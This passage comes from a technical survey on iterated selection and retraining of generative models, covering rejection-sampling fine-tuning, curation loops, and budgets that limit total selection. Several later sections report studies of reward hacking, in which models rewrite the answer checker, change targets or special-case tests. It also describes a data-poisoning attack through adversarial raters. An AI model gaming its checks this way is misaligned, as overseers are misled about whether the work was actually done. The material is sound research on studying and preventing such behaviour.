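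With finite samples, a rare flaw can also disappear by chance. Suppose each round draws a million patches, and the retrained model reproduces only what the kept set contains. The first round then contains one flawed patch on average, and sometimes none. Even if one gets in, it may be lost within a few rounds, because a single patch leaves only 1.1 copies on average. If we treat each copy's descendants as an independent branching process, the flaw takes over in about 18% of runs and disappears in the rest. The risk could be higher for a neural network, which could probably still produce an output that was missing from the kept set.

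### Most likely to pass, or best on average

Even without a deliberate flaw, repeated selection on noisy scores can favor the wrong option. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) demonstrates this with a dice game called Die4. A player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the results, but rolling a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. A strategy is a total at which the player stops.

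From a total of s, another roll adds 17/6 on average and has a one-in-six chance of losing s. Rolling again therefore raises the average score while s is below 17 and makes no difference at exactly 17, so targets of 17 and 18 tie for the best average score.

The researchers had populations of strategies play the game, then copied some of the players into the next generation. The winning strategy depended on how they chose the survivors.

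| Selection in each round | Target favored | Chance of reaching it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in proportion to score | 17 or 18 | 36–38% | 7.0 |
| Keep the top half | 11 | 52% | 6.5 |
| Keep the top tenth | 42 | 10% | 4.5 |

Keeping the top tenth favors a strategy that ends with nothing in nine games out of ten. Goschin and colleagues prove the general result for an infinitely large population without mutation. Under proportional selection, the population converges on the option with the highest average score, while keeping the top fraction θ makes it converge on the option with the highest (1 − θ) quantile, which is the score an option reaches or exceeds a fraction θ of the time. For the top half, that score is the median.

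The cutoff rises as weaker options disappear, and it settles where the eventual winner passes it exactly a fraction θ of the time. Every other option passes that cutoff less often, so its share shrinks each round. Once one option has taken over, further rejections only remove its attempts that scored low by chance.

A pass-or-fail test is a special case of proportional selection in which the score is 1 or 0, so the average score is the probability of passing. Repeated selection therefore finds the option most likely to pass, which may not have the best average quality. If quality varies among passing results, an option that barely passes every time beats one that usually does superbly but sometimes fails.

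The same problem affects the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure that closely resembles retraining on filtered outputs. It draws solutions from a distribution, scores them, refits the distribution to the top-scoring fraction and repeats. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that when scores are noisy, this maximizes a quantile, such as the score that a solution exceeds a tenth of the time, rather than the expected score. To fix this, they proposed weighting solutions in proportion to their scores.

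### One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning means training a language model on those of its own outputs that passed a filter. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as very common but poorly documented. One round usually goes as follows:

1. The developer chooses a set of prompts and a scorer, either a reward model or a program that checks answers.
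2. The current model produces several outputs for each prompt. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more.
3. The scorer rates the outputs, and the developer keeps some of them.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model to make the kept outputs more probable, with the same training objective as for human-written examples.

The last step, retraining on the kept outputs, changes the model itself. The kept outputs have the highest average log probability under their own distribution. A model with unlimited capacity and data would therefore reproduce that distribution exactly, and the formulas above assume this perfect fit.

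The third step determines which filter the loop repeats. Keeping every answer that a program marks as correct is close to applying a fixed, exact test. Keeping the best answer to each prompt is best-of-n, and its effect compounds when repeated. A developer can also keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the top five include two answers to one prompt and none to another. Repeating this selection shifts training towards prompts whose answers score high.

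Checking for correctness shifts the data too. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems and kept the correct ones. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers. The model never answered five of the 100 problems correctly, so the filter left nothing to learn from on those. Filtering applies 0.15 bits of selection to a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 6.6 bits to one it solves 1% of the time.

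Chaudhry also removed exact duplicates, as many developers do, which changes what an exact test does when repeated. Suppose two correct answers to a problem appear 90 and 10 times in a sample. After duplicates are removed, the training set contains one of each, and the next model produces them equally often. The rarer answer becomes five times as common in one round, even though both answers passed, so the log2(1/a) limit doesn't apply. Anil and colleagues use this effect deliberately when generating molecules. Their filter keeps one copy of each valid structure, which helps prevent the model from producing the same few repeatedly.

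The best-known early use was in Llama 2, the chat models that Meta released in 2023. In each round, Meta drew several answers per prompt from its latest large model, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the large model on the answers it kept. It also trained the smaller models on these answers. The early versions used only this method, and Meta later added reinforcement learning.

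If the reward model stayed fixed and each new model learned the distribution of winning responses perfectly, four rounds of best-of-10 would be equivalent to best-of-10,000. Llama 2's training was different because Meta kept collecting human ratings and retraining the reward model, so responses that exploited one reward model's errors might not score well under the next. At first, Meta trained each new Llama 2 model only on winning responses from the previous one. After one model got worse at writing rhymes, Meta added winners from all the earlier models.

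Developers still use rejection sampling, often as one stage among several and with another model's outputs. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on long agentic tasks, fine-tuned a small model on 40,820 successful runs by a larger one, Kimi K3. The runs came from 53,000 tasks under three agent programs. If each program attempted every task once, about 26% of attempts succeeded, or about 2 bits of selection. The smaller model's own outputs never went back through the filter, so the selection did not compound.

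*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for controlling physical systems, has a filtering stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. Its developers drew four candidate answers per query from the model produced by the first stage, kept about a million examples, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The earlier selection still affects the fresh copy, because its training data came from a model that had already been through that selection.

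### Retraining on what people prefer

Sometimes users do the filtering by picking their favorite output. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. Later models then train on a public dataset of these choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if this cycle repeats.

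In their setup, each output x has a fixed reward r(x). The current model draws K outputs, and a user picks one of them with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). The next model learns the distribution of the picks, and the cycle repeats. Users don't always choose the output with the highest reward, so each round of selection is fairly mild. One round multiplies any output's probability by less than K.

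In the main theorem, the model converges to the highest reward level present at the start. If several outputs share that reward, they keep their original proportions, and every other output disappears. The theorem assumes that the initial model gives the highest level some probability, however small, and that each new model can fit the selected outputs perfectly. Under those conditions, repeated mild preferences end in an argmax over everything the base distribution could produce.

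When users choose from a very large set, the update has a simple form:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x)·e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t).

After t rounds, the distribution is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)). A developer would get the same distribution by maximizing the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, with β = 1/t. The penalty for departing from the original model is therefore half as strong after two rounds as after one round, and a hundredth as strong after a hundred, even though nobody chose to weaken it.

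Iterated best-of-N loosens the KL penalty much faster than repeated training on a fixed reward. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N also solves a KL-regularized problem, with β = 1/(N − 1) and a reward based on an output's rank. Ten rounds of best-of-2 bring β to 1/1,023, while ten rounds with a fixed reward and β = 1 bring it to 1/10. The rewards differ, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but β falls exponentially with the number of rounds under best-of-N and only in inverse proportion under a fixed reward. Best-of-N continues to select strongly because each round ranks outputs against the current model's, while a fixed reward gives an output the same advantage every round.

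Applying the large-set formula to A, B and C, with the proxy score as the reward, shows why convergence may be undesirable.

| Rounds | Share of C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.74 |
| 32 | 49% | 0.55 |
| 60 | 94% | 0.24 |

The loop improves the model for about ten rounds and then makes it much worse. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, the average true value would have reached 0.87 in one round and stayed there.

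Ferbach and colleagues also describe how quickly the reward rises. In each round, the average of e^r increases by at least

((K − 1)/K)·Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r under the current model and r* is the highest reward. The more the outputs differ in reward, the greater the guaranteed gain. As better outputs take over, the variance falls to zero, and so does the improvement.

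But a flat reward curve doesn't prove that the loop has finished. Suppose nearly all outputs have the same reward, and one in a million has a reward 0.1 higher. The variance in reward is tiny, so the average reward barely changes at first. After 100 rounds with large choice sets, the rare output is only 2% of the total. After 138 rounds it is half, and after 200 it is nearly all of it. If that output is an exploit, a developer who checked the model at round 80 would have had little chance of noticing it.

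Real users also disagree. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random differences between ratings to the same model. With large choice sets, the loop converges to the outputs with the highest average of e^r, where r is the reward. These need not have the highest average reward. For example, if every user gives one output a reward of 1, while half give another output 0 and half give it 2, both outputs have an average reward of 1. But the average of e^r is about 2.7 for the first and 4.2 for the second, so the divisive output eventually replaces the one everybody moderately likes.

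Zhao and colleagues also show that the endpoint is unstable unless outside data is mixed in. Two outputs with equal rewards and equal initial shares stay at 50% each forever, but if one has a reward 0.01 higher, it makes up 99% of outputs after about 460 rounds. Given enough rounds, a small bias in the ratings can therefore determine the outcome.

### When preferences move with the model

The convergence theorem assumes that people's preferences stay the same, but people may come to like what they see most often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift users' opinions. They assume that after every round, users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the generative model's outputs.

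When preferences are fixed, the rewards determine which outputs win, but when preferences shift, the process can end with the model producing any single output and nothing else, and users preferring that output's features above all others. Wei and colleagues prove that if an output starts out dominant enough, preferences are already close to its features, and no other output has the same features, it drives out all the others at a geometric rate. They call this "winner lock-in".

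This can override what users originally wanted. Suppose 80% of a model's images are in style X and 20% in style Y, and users slightly prefer Y, giving it a reward of 0.55 against 0.45 for X. If users pick from large sets and their preferences stay fixed, Y makes up half the images after 14 rounds and 99% after about 60.

If preferences move halfway towards the current mix of images after each round, Y's share rises slightly in the first round, to 22%. But users have seen far more of X, so their reward for it rises to 0.62. From then on X gains in every round and makes up 99% of images by the seventh, even though every pick follows the users' preferences at the time.

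Besides the rewards, the result of such a loop depends on how common each output was at the start and how quickly preferences change, unless each round includes enough data from a fixed outside source to give the process a single endpoint. Ratings collected along the way would reveal little, because users would report growing satisfaction with a style they had originally liked less.

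## Experiments with repeated rounds of selection and retraining

The formulas for repeated filtering assume that each retrained model reproduces the distribution of the kept outputs exactly. Neural networks don't do this, so retraining can change a model even when the filter has nothing left to remove. Experiments on repeated selection therefore have to separate the effect of selecting outputs from the effect of repeatedly training on them.

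### Five generations of planning

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, fine-tuned a small open language model, Qwen3 4B, on its own successful plans. They trained a separate model for each of three planning domains, using 1,000 tasks per domain. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of up to 10 blocks. In Rovers, it directs up to five robots on Mars. In Sokoban, it pushes up to seven boxes onto marked squares without trapping them in corners.

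Each generation went as follows:

1. The current model attempted all 1,000 tasks.
2. A program checked every plan and discarded the invalid ones.
3. The researchers pooled the valid plans with those from all earlier generations. If a task had several, they kept the one with the fewest steps, and broke ties by choosing the shortest reasoning.
4. They fine-tuned the current model on the pool to produce the next generation.

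After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in Blocksworld, 401% in Rovers and 196% in Sokoban, averaged over three runs. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. The researchers continued to ten generations and saw smaller gains but no sign of model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that can occur when models train on their own outputs.

In Blocksworld they also ran a control that skipped the filter and trained on the model's outputs whether or not the plans were valid.

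| Generation | Tasks solved, with filter | Tasks solved, without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 52 |
| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 132 | 82 |
| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 4 | 142 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

The unfiltered loop gained 27 tasks and the filtered one gained 102, so about a quarter of the improvement required no selection. Corrêa and colleagues think the unfiltered model got better at the syntax of the planning language and at following instructions. The filtered loop also needed much less data. Its fifth generation trained on 356 outputs, compared with 4,017 for the unfiltered loop.

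The gains continued for three rounds, although an exact test should apply all its selection in the first. Incomplete fitting and new plans could explain this without any compounding of selection. A model that fitted the kept plans perfectly would have solved every task in the pool after one round, but each round of retraining brought this model only part of the way to that fit. Each generation also solved some tasks that no earlier generation had, which added new plans to the pool.

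The study tested the models on the same tasks that supplied the training data, so they may have memorized plans. A test on new tasks would have been more convincing, but memorization can't have been very effective, because the pool held a valid plan for each of 356 tasks and the fifth generation still solved only about 154 in one pass. Later generations also found longer plans. The base model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation produced many with up to 35.

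### Filtered training is reinforcement learning

Corrêa and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning on valid outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE samples outputs from the model and changes its parameters to make each output more probable, in proportion to the output's reward.

Write π(y) for the model's probability of producing output y, and ∇log π(y) for the change in parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Give each valid output a reward of 1 and each invalid one a reward of 0. If N₊ of N sampled outputs are valid, the REINFORCE update is

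(1/N)·Σ R_i·∇log π(y_i) = (N₊/N)·[(1/N₊)·Σ_valid ∇log π(y_i)].

The invalid outputs drop out because their reward is zero. The expression in square brackets is the update from fine-tuning on the valid outputs. The two methods therefore change the model in the same direction, and their step sizes differ only by a factor of N₊/N, the acceptance rate. Outputs from earlier generations add a second term, which weights them by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce them.

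Averaged over many samples, the bracketed expression in this proof equals the gradient of log a, where a is the model's probability of passing. Fine-tuning on the outputs that pass therefore moves selection from the filter into the model, which lowers log2(1/a), the number of bits the filter applies per acceptance. When every output passes, the average update is zero, consistent with the earlier result that an exact test stops adding selection. The pass rate can rise through any outputs that pass, including those that exploit errors in the test.

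The equivalence is exact only for a single step on fresh samples. Developers usually take many steps on one batch, and after the first step the samples no longer come from the current model.

The experiment also selected more strongly than a pass-or-fail reward would, because the researchers kept only the shortest plan for each task, so the standard for acceptance rose whenever a later generation found a shorter one. Keeping one plan per task also gave tasks the model solved once as much weight as tasks it solved every time. Performance got worse when the researchers kept several plans per task or broke ties at random, so the main reported gains don't come from threshold acceptance alone. The extra selection for short plans was probably slight, because different generations often found plans of the same length for the same task.

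Corrêa and colleagues are mainly interested in a version of this loop that nobody designs, in which people post the model outputs they like and developers later train new models on text from the web. The researchers say GPT-3.5's training data already included text people had made with GPT-3. By their proof, this amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward nobody wrote down, and it could work against a model's safety training. The planning experiments, where a program checks every plan, don't test that possibility.

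### Repetition without selection

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining amplifies a model's habits without a filter. If it did, even a filter that accepted everything would be dangerous. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They first fine-tuned a model on a few examples of one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the first model's outputs, another fresh copy on the second model's outputs, and so on. The acceptance rate was 100%, or zero bits of selection per cycle.

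GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

Traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, the researchers found 12 cases of amplification in 270 trials. With chat answers, the superstitious trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With two more seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The "bliss" trait, a mystical and effusive tone, stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle.

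The rare increases look partly like sampling noise. If 40% of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in a sample of 1,000. With small samples, a trait can therefore become more or less common from one cycle to the next by chance. When Roe and colleagues repeated four of the amplified chat runs with new random seeds, the superstitious trait grew in none of ten attempts and sycophancy grew in five of ten. When they also retrained the seeded model, none of the increases recurred. Noise alone would not explain why traits faded much more often than they grew, and they suggest that each round of imitation loses something.

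Amplification also tended to ruin the text. By the last cycles, the most superstitious chat model was producing little except lucky emojis.

The results changed when Roe and colleagues added a preference using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the chosen answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. They took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each cycle continued from the latest model, traits grew reliably, and in some runs they became extreme. The text usually stayed fairly coherent, though sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits mostly didn't grow.

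The standard formula for DPO's ideal solution shows why changes compound when each cycle starts from the latest model instead of the initial one. Suppose the latest model's odds of a superstitious answer over a neutral one are r times the initial model's, and let β be the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the model that starts the cycle. If training fits the preferences perfectly, restarting from the initial model changes r to r^(1/β), while continuing from the latest model changes it to r^(1 + 1/β). With β = 1 and r = 2, r stays at 2 under restarting but grows to 4, 16 and 256 over three cycles of continuing.

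This calculation also suggests that restarting is not a complete defense. With β = 0.1, a value that Roe and colleagues used in some runs, a perfect fit would raise the ratio from 2 to 1,024 in one cycle even after a restart. Restarting probably worked in their experiments because training stopped far short of a perfect fit. Consistent with this, traits grew despite restarts only when the researchers combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decayed, and even then the growth stopped after the second cycle.

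The experiments used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and two families of models, so their results may not hold in large training runs. Corrêa and colleagues' unfiltered control also improved by about half, so repeated retraining can have an effect even without filtering. But both studies found much larger and more dependable changes when selection favored some outputs over others in each cycle.

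### Refitting the scorer between rounds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains to score well on that reward model. Training for too long leads to overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Developers often repeat the process with new comparisons, which might correct the reward model's errors or give the language model new ones to exploit.

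In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small, 410-million-parameter language model. A much larger reward model replaced the human raters, and its "gold" score counted as the true reward. In each round, the larger model compared pairs of the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new, small reward model and optimized the language model against it.

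Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats, or 289 bits. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the scores or parameters of the successive reward models did no better overall than using the latest one.

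Results also depended on where the language model started each round. The most reliable method restarted it from the same fine-tuned model every time. When the researchers instead continued from the latest version, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A version that handled the comparison data the same way but restarted from the fine-tuned model improved every round. Fresh comparisons therefore didn't undo the damage once the language model had lost most of its variety.

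These results don't contradict Ferbach and colleagues' theorem that repeated curation converges on the highest-reward outputs, because the theorem assumes a fixed reward and Wolf and colleagues changed the reward every round. When the scorer is refitted each round, an error can compound only if it persists through each refit. In the earlier example, once selection had made the overrated output C common, people would compare it with A, the refitted scorer would give it a low score, and the next round would select against it.

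Restarting the language model also breaks the theorem's assumption that each round selects from the previous round's outputs. After a restart, earlier rounds influence the next model only through the reward model's training data.

The gold score is still a fixed target in this experiment. As the proxies come to match it, the loop should increasingly favor whatever the gold model rates highest, as the theorem would predict for that reward. Wolf and colleagues treat the gold score as correct by definition, so their setup can't show what happens when raters make the same mistake every time. In that case, refitting would teach each new reward model the same mistake.

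### Collapse when the reward stays fixed

Experiments with image generators come closer to the fixed-reward case. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied flow models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, in directions that a network has learned. The simplest way to improve such a model with a reward is to generate images, weight each by its reward, retrain on the weighted set and repeat. The paper reports that this method collapses in practice.

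If the retrained model fits the selected data perfectly in every round, the earlier formula for a noisy test applies, with the reward replacing the chance of passing. The odds of generating an image with a reward of 0.55 rather than one with a reward of 0.50 then grow by 10% each round, or 117-fold over 50 rounds.

The formula explains a loss of variety but not a fall in reward, because exact reweighting never lowers the average reward. If the images break down, imperfect fitting must be contributing. Liao and colleagues also blame the use of positive weights, which train the model to copy certain images but give it no direct signal to avoid bad ones. This wouldn't matter with a perfect fit, since making some images more probable makes the rest less probable, but an imperfectly fitted network may keep producing bad images that share features with good ones.

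One comparison is close to threshold acceptance with a rising bar. The original method gives above-average images positive weights and below-average images negative weights, so the model moves away from those images. The comparison sets every negative weight to zero, leaving only the above-average images. A 2.5-billion-parameter image model trained this way collapsed, with or without a penalty on how far each update moved it, while the version with negative weights trained stably.

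The penalty compared the model with an average of its own recent versions, so it limited how fast the model changed but not how much it could change in total. That may be part of the reason it didn't help.

Repeated optimization didn't always end in collapse, at least over the number of rounds tested. With negative weights and the penalty, a 64-billion-parameter model was still improving on PickScore, a predictor of human preferences, after 2,000 rounds, while two existing methods had levelled off well before then. In a separate run of 500 rounds on three scorers, the model also improved on four scorers it had not trained on. Those four were also automated, and some were designed to measure much the same preferences, so this test would not have revealed errors shared by all the scorers.

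### When some raters want a worse model

The rating errors described so far were accidental. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a competitor's platform so that the competitor's next model trains on them.

One experiment repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Simulated users gave airplanes a reward of 10 and each later class one point less than the one before, down to 1 for trucks. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, a reward model trained on the users' comparisons helped select 25,000 of them, and the generator retrained on those. Keeping half of the images is one bit of selection per round if a fixed cutoff alone decides which images are kept.

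With unaltered comparisons, the generator produced more and more airplanes, as the convergence theorem predicts. The researchers then reversed 20% of the comparisons, using an algorithm that looked for the changes most likely to make the learned reward oppose the users' real one. The generator came to produce mostly horses, ships and trucks, the classes users liked least. Reversing a random 20% had a much weaker effect, which varied a lot from run to run.

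A generator that made all ten classes equally often would have an average reward of 5.5. After one round, honest curation gave 6.36, while five versions of the attack gave between 5.47 and 5.65, roughly what a model would score without useful feedback. The attacked model developed a strong preference for the wrong classes only after repeated rounds. Image quality barely declined over those rounds, so a check for blurry or distorted pictures would not have caught the problem.

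A minority can win such a contest by choosing more decisively than the majority. Suppose half of a model's outputs are of a type that honest users slightly prefer, with a reward advantage of 0.1. If 80% of the choices are honest and the other 20% always go to the worse type, the better type's share falls to 42% after one round and 11% after ten, according to Wei and Zhang's update formula for large choice sets. If the reward advantage were above about 0.22, the better type would remain among the outputs but never make up all of them.

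Mixing real images back into the training data limited the drift by pulling the class proportions towards those of the real data, but it didn't restore the users' preferences. Real data can keep a model close to where it started without indicating which outputs people want. The simulated attackers had an unrealistic advantage, because they knew in advance what fraction of their changes would reach the training set.

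### Filters that pass the wrong lesson

Automatic checks are harder to manipulate than users, but a model may still learn to cheat them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring this. The model has to combine a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It can edit both the problem file and the file that checks the answer, so it can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the check to always pass. The researchers can verify the arithmetic separately to see which passing answers are correct.

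Of about 16,000 solutions collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, the 15,599 that passed the filter were kept. This acceptance rate of about 97% amounts to only 0.04 bits of selection. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of the kept solutions (fewer than 200), typically because it couldn't find a correct answer.

Fine-tuning other models on this set left their cheating rate near zero. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning with the same check as the main reward, and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates above 96%. Neither learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed close to zero even with the fine-tuning, so a small number of cheating examples doesn't always lead to widespread cheating.

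The cheating in the training data also affected how models later cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check, as o4-mini sometimes had. A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target instead.

In another test, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Llama3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three cases, and a higher starting share only made it reach that level sooner. This resembles the earlier example of a rare flaw that always passes, where a more common flaw took over sooner. In Qwen2.5-3B, the starting share also affected the final cheating rate, which was about 19% with 5% cheats and roughly 50% with the larger shares.

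*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a flawed check can quickly go wrong once a model cheats often. The study used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It ran for 20 rounds and sampled only 320 answers in total.

| | Start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the check accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
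| Answers that were correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five random seeds moved in the same direction, and a second starting model showed the same pattern.

The table's figures imply that the check accepted nearly every correct answer. Perfect retraining on the accepted answers would therefore have raised the share of correct answers to about 44% and kept it there. Instead the share fell almost to zero, so the training favored wrong accepted answers over right ones even though the check treated them alike. This is likely because one trick can work on every prompt, so each success makes the trick more probable everywhere, while a correct answer to one problem may do little to help the model solve the next. The log2(1/a) limit assumes that retraining introduces no fitting error of this kind.

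Selection is more likely to reinforce cheating when tasks are difficult. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model frequently cheated in early runs by copying the reference program it was supposed to improve. When a model can't solve the task, cheating outputs may be the only ones that earn a reward. If 0.1% of attempts are correct and 0.5% cheat successfully, five out of six accepted outputs are cheats. The developers switched to a stronger model, which also found ways around the check, so they tightened it.

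A model can pick up a tendency to cheat from its training data even when a filter has correctly removed every answer that cheats. The 2025 experiment *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the model could pass it only by writing a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and the model wrote one 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem and kept only the honest ones, checking them with a language model and then by hand, which left 146 examples.

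They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than before, and nearly as often as a model trained only on cheating solutions with the original prompt left in. When the researchers kept the prompt in the honest examples, fine-tuning reduced cheating as expected.

The filter had examined only the final code, but fine-tuning also trained the model on the reasoning. In half of the kept examples, the reasoning mentioned the test cases, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them. With the prompt removed, the model learned to reason this way without being told to. The prompt had shifted the base distribution before filtering, and removing the dishonest answers didn't reverse the shift.

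The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every case, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they didn't train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation directly. They think the effect almost certainly isn't why today's leading models cheat.

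All of these cases involve retraining. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested selection without it. An agent drew several possible actions at every turn, and a second model picked the best. Neither model was changed, so a trick that succeeded in one run would not become more common in the next. A judge then looked for cheating, such as edited tests or copied solutions, in all 2,300 attempts that had passed their tests. It found 17 cases, at most three in any setting. No setting differed significantly from its baseline without selection, but with so few cases per setting, the comparison could have detected only a large increase.

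## Ways to bound the total selection

An overseer can decide in advance how much likelier any run may become and divide that allowance among the decisions. Suppose the limit is 100 for a run of 1,000 decisions. Any hidden cost, additive or not, can then rise at most 100-fold, and a disaster with a base probability of one in a million stays at or below one in 10,000. If every step has the same acceptance rate a, the limit requires (1/a)^1000 ≤ 100, so

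a ≥ 100^(−1/1000) ≈ 0.9954.

Each step may therefore reject only about 0.46% of proposals, or roughly five redraws in the whole run. With standard normal scores, this raises the run's total score by about 13, compared with 798 for a top-half filter at each step. The per-step limit is tighter for longer runs. Over 10,000 decisions, each step may reject 0.046% of proposals, and the total gain is only about 16.

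Such a lenient filter can still catch rare bad actions. Suppose one proposal in 250 would destroy data, and the scorer ranks all of these below everything else. Without a filter, 98% of runs would include at least one, but rejecting the lowest-scoring 0.46% of proposals removes them all.

Equal shares also waste the budget if some decisions matter more than others. If one decision's score has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 999 have a standard deviation of 1, accepting only the top 1% at that decision gains about 267. An overseer could keep a running total of log2(1/a) and stop redrawing when it reaches 6.6 bits, the logarithm of 100. Vetoes could continue after that, because a veto makes only the default action more likely.

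The main objection to the budget is that it guards against harms that may not exist. If decisions are independent and no harm depends on more than three of them, the earlier bound of a^−3 applies. Each step could then reject 78% of proposals under the same 100-fold limit, and the run would gain about 1,360. An overseer who can't rule out harms like the million-bit trading program gives up about 99% of that gain.

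### Accepting whole episodes, or parts of them

The same limit allows a larger gain when the overseer scores complete episodes. Accepting only the top 1% of episodes also makes any episode at most 100 times as likely, but the gain is about 84 instead of 13. However, the agent has to generate 100 complete episodes on average for each one it keeps, which takes 100,000 proposed actions instead of about 1,005.

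Scoring blocks of actions gives most of the benefit for much less work. In the table, every rule has a joint limit of 100 over 1,000 independent decisions.

| Actions scored together | Share accepted | Gain | Actions proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 31 | 1,047 |
| 100 | 63% | 60 | 1,585 |
| 500 | 10% | 78 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 84 | 100,000 |

Blocks of 100 get about 70% of the whole-episode gain with less than 2% of the proposals.

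Rejecting an episode or a block helps only if the agent can undo it. A coding agent can work in a copy of the project and throw the copy away, but it can't unsend an email. If the agent acts in the real world and the overseer scores each episode afterwards, the 99 episodes rejected for every one accepted have already done their harm. A simulator avoids this only for the effects it models. The overseer could instead score a written plan, but an agent planning 1,000 actions can't predict how the environment will respond to each one.

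Quantilal policies avoid repeated attempts by limiting how often the agent visits each situation, but computing one requires a complete model of the environment.

### Mixing reference data into every round

In a training loop, the developer can limit the total selection by adding data from a fixed source in every round. Ferbach and colleagues analyze a loop in which a share s of the training data consists of outputs that users picked from sets of K outputs. The rest comes from a reference distribution, which can be real data or the initial model's outputs.

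Let R be the largest likelihood ratio between the current model and the reference distribution. Since a pick from K outputs raises any probability less than K-fold, the largest ratio after another round is at most

(1 − s) + s·K·R.

If s is below 1/K, this never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK), no matter how many rounds follow. Ferbach and colleagues state the result for the KL divergence, which is at most the logarithm of that bound.

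When users pick one of K = 4 pictures, as on Midjourney, the picked images must make up less than 25% of the training data for the bound to hold. At 20%, no image ever becomes more than four times as likely as under the reference distribution, so the KL divergence stays below 2 bits. The same argument applies with K = 2 to a filter that keeps the top half of each round's outputs. If filtered outputs make up 40% of the data, no output ever becomes more than three times as likely as under the reference distribution. Without reference data, that ratio could exceed a million after twenty rounds.

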